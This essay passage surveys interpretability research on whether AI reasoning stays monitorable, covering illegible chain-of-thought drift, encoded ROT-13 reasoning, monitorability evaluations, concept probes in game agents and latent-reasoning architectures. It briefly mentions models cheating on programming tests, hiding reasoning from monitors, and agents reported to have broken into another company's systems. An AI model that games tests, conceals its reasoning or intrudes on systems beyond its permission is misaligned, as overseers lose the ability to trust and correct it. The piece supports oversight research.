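The text that some large models write has changed far more visibly. The word "marinade" in the earlier example comes from a report by the evaluation organization METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used it in its reasoning for no clear reason. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from another OpenAI model, o3.

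In October 2025, Jose reported that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026) in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, removing these passages made the models considerably less accurate. They take this to suggest that the passages are meaningful to the model even if people can't read them.

The comment about o3 argues instead that the model's phrases are unlikely to be an efficient code, since an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row. On this view, the wording drifted because nothing rewarded the model for staying close to human language. The comment also draws on the idea of vestigial reasoning, in which a model learns useless habits during training, possibly because every token in a successful answer is reinforced equally.

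The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the illegible passages mean something, because text can be useful without meaning anything. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Each extra token gives a model another pass through its layers, which allows more computation. Deleting an illegible passage removes that extra computation along with whatever the passage meant. It also leaves the model with an interrupted text unlike anything it would have written. A phrase could also begin as drift and become useful later in training.

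How interpretability tools should treat the odd words depends on which explanation is right. If the words are leftovers, a tool can ignore them without losing information. If they only give the model room to compute, the reasoning is in the activations and can't be read from the words. If they form a code, the activations at each word should have a consistent meaning that a tool could learn.

Sullivan and Koller also explain mathematically why drift is possible. They define drift as the gap between a model's probability distribution over chains of thought and answers and the distribution of human writing. A reward for the answer alone does not limit this gap, because a model could replace its English reasoning with a private code and still earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning does limit it, because the training loss penalizes every departure from the example text.

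They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning as models improve. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that people answer a certain question correctly 70% of the time, and consider the answers alone. If the model is correct with probability q, the drift is

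0.7 × ln(0.7 / q) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / (1 − q))

This is 0 when q is 70%, 0.15 at 90%, 0.78 at 99% and 1.46 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as q approaches 100%. A model that explains every answer in plain English could drift this far just by being right more often than people.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answer alone can produce the drift. They reply that if a model follows typical human reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, yet answers correctly, its words must have changed meaning. But the model might instead write a correct explanation that people could follow, though they would rarely have thought of it. DeepSeek's model did perform slightly worse when it was rewarded for using a single language, which shows that making reasoning readable can reduce performance in practice.

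Their experiments used three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and school mathematics problems. To measure legibility, they gave other language models part of a chain of thought without the question and had them guess the answer that followed. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models harder to follow than fine-tuning did, even at similar accuracy, but it made almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

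Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model learns new behaviour and is slight when training only brings out what the model can already do. This fits the small changes Du and colleagues measured in another Qwen model, but the evidence is limited because Sullivan and Koller tested only three small models on one set of problems. Copies of the Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at interpreting each other's reasoning than fine-tuned copies were. If that holds for larger models, a reader trained on text from one run may not be able to interpret text from another.

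### Decoding a taught cipher

A model's reasoning may still be readable from its internals when its chain of thought is not. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13 but give its final answers in English. ROT-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that took several steps, such as naming the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, without being told that she was Sally Ride.

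The researchers applied the logit lens to the encoded reasoning. In the middle-to-late layers, most clearly around layer 58, the top-ranked token often matched the English translation of the word the model was about to finish writing in cipher. They collected these tokens, dropped repetitions and had a small language model turn the result into readable paragraphs, which a larger model then compared with the true reasoning. The reconstruction worked best when they kept only the lens's high-confidence tokens, and no step required knowledge of the cipher.

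Fang and Marks produced this code with supervised fine-tuning, however, not reinforcement learning. They converted the model's own English reasoning to ROT-13 and trained the model to reproduce it, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The easiest solution for the model was probably to keep reasoning in English and encode the words just before output, which fits the lens readings. The model they started from had also learned its reasoning by imitation, since DeepSeek made its distilled models without a reinforcement-learning stage.

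Fang and Marks acknowledge this limit and warn that a code formed under reinforcement learning could be more complex and further from English, in both the activations and the text. Their result still shows that a model's activations can be legible when its text is not.

### Monitorability as training grows

For the largest models, the best measurements concern the text of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. In some, researchers change a task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor must detect that a model cheated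 on a programming test.

OpenAI tracked these scores during two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is the most direct evidence against a rapid loss of readable reasoning, but OpenAI stresses that it has only two data points and that much larger runs could behave differently. The runs also predate Astra, which has a recurrent architecture. The evaluations test whether a monitor can predict behaviour, so a chain of thought with strange words can still score well if it reveals the model's plan.

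Model size had a clearer effect on how easily a model could be monitored. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range and gave them all the same reinforcement-learning tasks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation. A larger model can do more work within each token, so less of that work appears in the text.

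Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of its model Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning. Over 200 steps, the average score of its reasoning on a set of science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines completeness and legibility. Then rewarding chains of thought that carried more information about the final output recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the saving in length. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, so developers have a reason to reward it whether or not outcome rewards alone cause drift.

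Deliberate concealment is a separate risk, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* is more encouraging about it. A model that has difficulty controlling what it writes while it reasons should also have difficulty hiding a plan from a monitor.

OpenAI does not report what share of training compute it used for reinforcement learning in either run. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how much larger a run would have to be before the results stopped applying, or to check the concern's first premise, that outcome rewards will make up a larger share of training.

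### Whether small changes will stay small

Short runs change a model so little because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer samples 16 answers, as DeepSeek did. The chance of at least one success is about 1.6%. Otherwise, all the answers earn the same reward, each advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training with sparse rewards cannot take a model past the limits of its starting point. Du and colleagues gave a base model 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that it had failed and its reinforcement-trained copy had solved. The base model solved every problem at least once.

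Sullivan and Koller cite a further reason, the RL's Razor hypothesis that reinforcement learning favours the solutions closest to the original model.

Neither reason guarantees that changes stay small in a longer run. Once training has raised the success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 28%, and the model begins to learn from the problem. Developers can then move on to problems that were out of reach at the start. They can also reward partial progress, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that sufficiently dense and accurate rewards can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows. If a problem is very unfamiliar, even the solution closest to the original model may be far from it.

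The small changes measured so far come mainly from modest training runs on mathematics that the models could already partly do. Unlike some game-playing agents, these models were also all first trained on human text, which gave their representations a human starting point to stay near. A better test would train a dictionary on the base model alone, then apply it without refitting to activations from the model's own reasoning throughout a long run on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI could do this for the two runs in which it has already measured the text.

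## Concepts that people may not share: evidence from game-playing agents

Some game-playing agents start with random weights and learn only from wins, losses and points, without human examples. If rewarding a network for its results moves its representations away from human ones, the effect should be strongest in these agents.

### Why concepts might converge or diverge

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims. Most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away, so a short summary is enough to predict those distant effects. Ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind. And many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. In symbols, a good summary satisfies

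P(distant events | every detail) = P(distant events | summary)

An office building with 100 identical lamps, each on or off, has 2^100 possible lighting patterns. The load on the power station depends only on how many lamps are on, which has 101 possible values. Representing that number is therefore useful for any system that predicts the load, whether or not the system learned from people.

The main objection is that the right summary depends on what a system has to predict. A burglar watching the same building needs to know which rooms are lit, and the total doesn't help. An AI system with unusual sensors or goals might need summaries that people never needed. The hypothesis also allows for summaries that nobody has discovered yet. Temperature predicts much of what a gas does, but for most of history nobody could measure it.

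Huh and colleagues made a related claim about trained networks in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it, models approach a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. To test this, researchers give two networks the same items and measure how similarly the networks arrange them internally.

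Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these similarity scores can rise just because networks get wider or deeper. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of luck by scrambling the pairing between the two networks' items and recomputing the scores. After they corrected for it, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but not the same distances between them.

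Suppose one network places cat, dog, van and truck at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 3, 50 and 52. The distances differ, but each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. A person could still recognize the group of animals and the group of vehicles in either network.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend, so whether models converge in overall geometry remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that agreement between models wouldn't prove they had all found a single underlying reality, but interpretability tools don't need that stronger claim. A bigger problem here is that the evidence comes largely from models trained on pictures people took and text people wrote, so it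 is a weak guide to agents trained on reward alone.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of modern interpretability research, expected models to share human concepts up to a point. Evan Hubinger described this view in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warned that the account was an interpretation. On this view, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts and use confused ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. The post's example is that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. Around human level, interpretability falls again as models start using concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger suspected that this final drop depends on the overseer and might not occur for one with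 AI assistance.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, asks what to do if the drop does come. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the picture stays the same. The system may well represent the theft, but perhaps in its own terms, none of which corresponds neatly to "the diamond is still there". This is an ontology mismatch, where two models divide the same world into different things.

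One could train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the system's activations, using cases that people can label. But a reporter that translates the system's information about the diamond would fit those labels no better than one that predicts what a person looking at the camera picture would believe. Their answers differ only when the picture misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

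### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. People supplied the rules and designed the network, but they gave it no human games to learn from. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these to explore possible continuations.

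McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to find out whether the network had formed human concepts anyway. They took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility. They also wrote 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. They fitted new probes for every layer and for many checkpoints across a million training steps, to see when and where in the network each concept appeared.

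Some concepts are easy to work out from the board itself, so the study also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. Many concepts stayed hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first 10 of the 20 layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's result from the difference in piece counts alone. After 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the values that human players use, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. When they added more concepts to the prediction, material mattered early, while king safety and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

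Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, studied games between different checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the network's valuation of pieces was crude at 16,000 steps and solid at 32,000, and that king safety accounted for much of the later improvement. His analysis and the linear probes gave much the same order of development, which makes it less likely that the probe results reflected an accident of the data.

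So a network trained without human games came to represent many human concepts. But such overlap is likely in chess, because AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal, and concepts such as check follow directly from the rules. The researchers also tested the probes on positions from human games, where human concepts should apply best.

Two of their results look like the downward part of Olah's curve. As AlphaZero grew stronger, linear probes of the network became better and then worse at predicting Stockfish's score for threats. Stockfish's score for material also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. This might mean that AlphaZero was moving to alien concepts. It might equally mean that the network had learned to judge threats better than an old chess engine's formula, or that later layers drop information once they have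 used it. A probe trained on the old formula can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also split the activations into recurring parts without using any labels. They could make sense of some parts, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

AlphaZero's choice of first move also developed differently from that of human players, narrowing during training while theirs broadened over the centuries. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them nearly equal probability, which corresponds to 4.32 bits of uncertainty. By the end of training, this had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, equivalent to little more than one move, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to nearly four.

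Separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed from each other. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs gave a knight move about 90% probability, while two others gave it less than 8% and favored a pawn move. Many experts consider the moves equally good. Networks can evidently share the basic concepts of a game and still favor different moves, so a tool that had learned the preferences of one run could mislead its users about another.

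### Chess concepts that human games lack

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that nobody has defined. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumes that each one corresponds to a direction in the activations. It uses AlphaZero's own choices in place of human labels.

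They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that explains the disagreement was probably one that the network learned late. For each position, the search had produced a best line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a vector v with

v · (activation on the best line) ≥ v · (activation on an inferior line)

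at every move along the lines. Among all the vectors that satisfy these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

For example, suppose the activations after two successive moves are (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1) on the best line, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1) on an inferior one. The differences are (1, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0). We require v to score the best line at least 1 higher after each move, because without a margin a vector of zeros would do. The smallest solution is (1, 0, 0). The first number is then the candidate concept. AlphaZero's preferred play increases it, but the procedure doesn't reveal what it means.

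The method produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them twice.

To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a student on positions that exemplified it. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of such positions. They then tested the student on new examples of the concept. For comparison, they trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these copies improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

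To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and recorded the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the grandmasters' directions, however many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

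The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play would count as new. The two sets of games also produced activations that spanned fairly similar numbers of independent directions. At the last layer of the network's main body, the number was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

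| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts count as independent samples. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error.

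What the grandmasters learned is less clear. They may have learned the specific concepts, or only that AlphaZero's answer tends to be a strange-looking move. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped settle the question.

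The concepts were unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defences, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, together worth only six pawns, in return for a lasting advantage. The sacrifice works only because Black's king is less well defended. Every step makes sense once pointed out, though a grandmaster described the idea behind another puzzle for the same concept as "not natural". The researchers struggled to say what the puzzles for this concept had in common.

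The chess work is relevant to the nameless quantity in the pump network because Schut and colleagues found directions that nobody had labelled and apparently taught some of their content through examples, without putting it into words. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects this work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and cites an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods of this kind should scale to superhuman systems. But the chess experiment had advantages that might not be available with other superhuman systems. AlphaZero's search provided a ranked list of alternatives for every position, and the pupils were among the best players in the world, though even they matched AlphaZero on fewer than half of the new puzzles.

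### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and success requires planning. AlphaZero plans with a search procedure that its programmers wrote. A model-free agent learns to turn what it sees into a move, without such a procedure or a built-in model of what its actions will do.

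Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent plans anyway. Their agent runs its three layers three times before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. They guessed that a plan would consist of simple facts about squares, such as which way, if any, the agent will next push a box off a given square. They recorded the agent playing 3,000 levels and used its later moves to label its earlier activations, so no one had to label examples by hand.

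A probe that reads the 32 numbers at one square has only 160 parameters, so it could hardly solve the puzzle on its own. These probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route turned out to be blocked, the arrows changed to another. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the plan became more accurate during the wait.

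Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by editing them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and the direction for the first step to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

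| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Agent rerouted, random directions | Box rerouted | Box rerouted, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar length also worked fairly often, and their success varied greatly from one draw to the next. The averages therefore make the comparison look clearer than it is, but the probe directions did better in every case. After an edit, the probes usually showed a new plan along the long route, so the edit had done more than disrupt the agent's move at one square.

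Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already studied a closely related network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Training had rewarded this behavior because it gave the network extra time to compute, though it looks like confusion to an observer.

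*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, explains much of how the network builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. The group inspected all of them and found 59 that store parts of the plan. For instance, a high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

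In a corridor of five squares, for example, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the network first activates "push right" at square 1, where the box stands, and at square 4, next to the target. Small grids of weights, which the network applies at every square, then extend the path forwards to square 2 and backwards to square 3, where the two halves meet. If a wall blocks the path, the network puts a negative value at that point. The same weights carry this value back along the path, erasing the path so that another route can take over. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

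The researchers checked this account in several ways. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

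Taufeeque and colleagues also show a weakness of probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for editing along a probe's direction. For box movements, the figures were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They say the probes had given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. A probe can thus predict behaviour well even when its direction differs from the one the network uses.

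The path channels don't represent a route's length. This would have been hard to guess from the agent's behaviour, because it loses a small amount of reward with each step and prefers short routes. The agent tends to choose short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who had probed these channels for route length might have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the agent was indifferent to it.

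Even here, 21 of the 96 channels, or 22%, remained without a label.

### CoinRun and Ms. Pac-Man

An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs through randomly generated levels, past enemies and saws, to reach a coin. The researchers used a different method, attribution, which divides the network's estimate of its future success among the parts of the image and the features that the network detected there. This let them see, for example, that a saw had lowered the estimate. When they altered the weights so that the agent no longer responded to saws, it ran into them far more often.

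They also trained agents on different numbers of levels and found that features became easier to interpret with more levels. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorize them, while one that sees many has to recognize saws and enemies wherever they appear. This result fits the rising part of Olah's curve, though it concerns the variety of the training data more than the strength of the agent. Attribution has since lost some favour, and Bush and colleagues decided against it for their Sokoban agent because its results can depend on subjective interpretation.

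Sparse autoencoders gave a more mixed result on Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects points in a maze while avoiding ghosts. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained 24 small agents and fitted an autoencoder to a 512-neuron layer in each. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which 50 could be active at a time. An earlier paper on the project, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, had predicted that the method would work very well on this game because only a few of the things an agent should track matter at any moment.

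Some features made sense. One responded most strongly when the player was leaving the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up there, and it discouraged the agent from turning back. But a large minority of the features that looked promising had no clear meaning. Between 70% and 85% of the features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in 2,500 test games. In earlier work, dead and nearly dead features together had made up as much as 10% to 50%. DuPlessie concluded that the autoencoders found interpretable features less effectively than research on language models would suggest.

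The dead features may be due more to the game than to reinforcement learning. Sparse autoencoders are meant for networks that represent more concepts than they have neurons. In 17 of the 24 agents, the autoencoder used fewer than 512 features, less than one per neuron, so these agents may have had few overlapping concepts to separate. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one feature responded to two unrelated situations even though the dictionary had hundreds of unused entries that could have separated them. DuPlessie could not explain why. The study also didn't compare these agents with agents of the same design that had learned the game by imitating people, so it can't show that reward training caused these problems.

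### What carries over to larger systems

These agents are evidence against the strongest form of the concern, that training on results alone makes a network unreadable. None of them learned from human examples, yet simple tools still found chess concepts, plans and obstacles in them. In the Sokoban and CoinRun agents, researchers confirmed the findings by changing the network and watching its behaviour change.

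But the agents are small. The Ms. Pac-Man networks had fewer than 880,000 parameters, while the language model that learned to write code had 7 billion, about 8,000 times as many. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect 96 channels one by one, but researchers could not do that for a network with millions of features. They also knew where to look, because the Sokoban network stores information about each square at a matching place in its activations. Language models have no match as direct between places in their activations and the things they write about.

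The agents' worlds are also completely known. A chess engine can label 100,000 positions for king safety without human help, but no program can do the same for hidden intentions in conversations. In most of these studies, the researchers also had a good idea of what to look for. Every Sokoban player, for example, thinks about which way to push a box. Where the researchers didn't know what to look for, as in AlphaZero's later layers, most of what they found remained unexplained.

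Bush and colleagues labelled activations with what the agent did later, a technique that could carry over more easily to language models because it requires no theory of how the agent thinks. Researchers could train probes to predict a language model's later actions from its earlier activations in tasks with many steps. This would work only for actions that occur often enough in the records to learn from, so it would help little with rare or new kinds of misbehaviour.

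The games hardly test ontology mismatch. In chess and Sokoban, the agent and the observer both see the whole board, so nothing corresponds to a tampered camera. The closest case is a judgement such as "White is better", where a person might see only a lost queen while AlphaZero rates the position highly. Even then, people can play the game out and see who wins, whereas in the vault they have only the camera picture to judge by.

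## Reasoning that never becomes text

The game-playing agents never wrote anything down, so researchers could study their plans only through their moves and activations. Language models have been easier to oversee because they write out much of their reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model passes some intermediate results from step to step as vectors instead of text, so anyone who wants to follow that reasoning has to read activations.

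Developers have practical reasons to try latent reasoning. Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens conveys at most about 15.6 bits of information, while the 1,600 numbers in the vector behind that choice take up 25,600 bits at 16 bits each. A network can't use all of those bits, but turning the vector into a word clearly discards a lot of information. Latent reasoning also takes fewer steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The version that wrote out its reasoning used about 30 tokens per problem and got 59% right, while a latent version used about 13 and got 56% right.

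### Three designs

An ordinary language model uses its final vector to choose a word, which then becomes part of the next input. Two experimental methods, Coconut and CODI, feed the vector back in instead of the word, though CODI first passes it through a small extra network. The model does this a fixed number of times, six in the experiments below, then returns to writing words and gives its answer.

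Both methods rely on written solutions during training. With Coconut, developers start with a model that writes out its reasoning and replace the written steps with vectors in stages until none are left. With CODI, one model learns to solve each problem both in words and in vectors, and training pushes its activations just before the answer to be the same in both cases.

A model with recurrent depth sends a vector through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes one such model, Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers, and whoever runs it can choose to repeat the shared layers 8, 32 or 64 times per token. Repeating layers takes about as much computation as running the same number of separate layers, but the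 model needs less memory because it stores the shared weights only once. Huginn can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between tokens.

The oldest design, the classic recurrent neural network, carries a hidden state across the whole text. It updates this state with each token it reads and never has to convert the state into text.

### How long a model can think without writing

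These designs differ in serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without writing an intermediate result as text. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a model can't shorten the chain by doing more calculations at once.

An ordinary transformer has limited serial depth, even though attention brings in vectors from earlier tokens. Each layer can read only what the layers below it computed at those earlier positions, so information moves up the stack whenever it moves along the text. Once it reaches the top, it can get back to the bottom only as a written token. If the model instead carries a state between tokens, the result at one token feeds into the start of the computation at the next. This removes the limit, so the chain of computation gets longer with every token.

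Take an imaginary model with 50 layers that processes 1,000 tokens:

| Design | Longest chain of layers that bypasses written words |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 50 |
| All 50 layers looped four times per token | 200 |
| Six vectors fed back as inputs | 350 |
| Hidden state carried across the text | 50,000 |

The figure for six vectors is 350 because the model also needs one pass to produce the first of them. If the text were ten times as long, the last figure would rise to 500,000, but the others would stay the same unless developers chose to raise them.

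How much serial depth is too much? Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a threshold that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses. On this definition, a model relies primarily on text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses words that at least some people can understand. Roger estimates that one pass through GPT-3, which has 96 layers, takes about 400 serial operations. That leaves room for

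100,000 ÷ 400 = 250 passes

Even Huginn relies on text by this standard. With 64 loops, it runs 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers per token. At GPT-3's rate of roughly four operations per layer, that is a little over 1,000 operations, or about 1% of the threshold.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the statement by Korbak and colleagues on preserving readable reasoning, thinks limits on how many layers a model can go through before it writes a token give little assurance. He had asked experts in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what circuits of a given size and depth can compute. So far they had agreed that a limit on depth is informative only if it is very low. Irving calls a limit that allows hundreds of layers "a fake bound".

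Experiments on unwritten reasoning support Irving's worry. Researchers measured how long a task models could complete without a chain of thought, and found that models with 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long. If this held generally, doubling the number of layers would let a model handle tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on these experiments, warns that the measurements on open models had several confounders, and expects an extra loop through existing layers to help less than adding the same number of new layers.

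It's also unclear whether developers could use hundreds of loops. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, but later looped models have used fewer. Ouro used four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, used two. In one set of small experiments, ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. But a little looping does seem to reduce training computation. Raschka cites a September 2026 study which estimated that applying the middle layers twice saved 6.8% to 18% of the computation needed to reach the same quality.

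### Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts were alarmed and feared people would lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. He said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

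Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This largely answered the fear that Astra did most of its thinking in vectors. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same serial depth as one that runs 64 layers once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, and that a looped model might be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth, because reusing weights restricts what it can compute.

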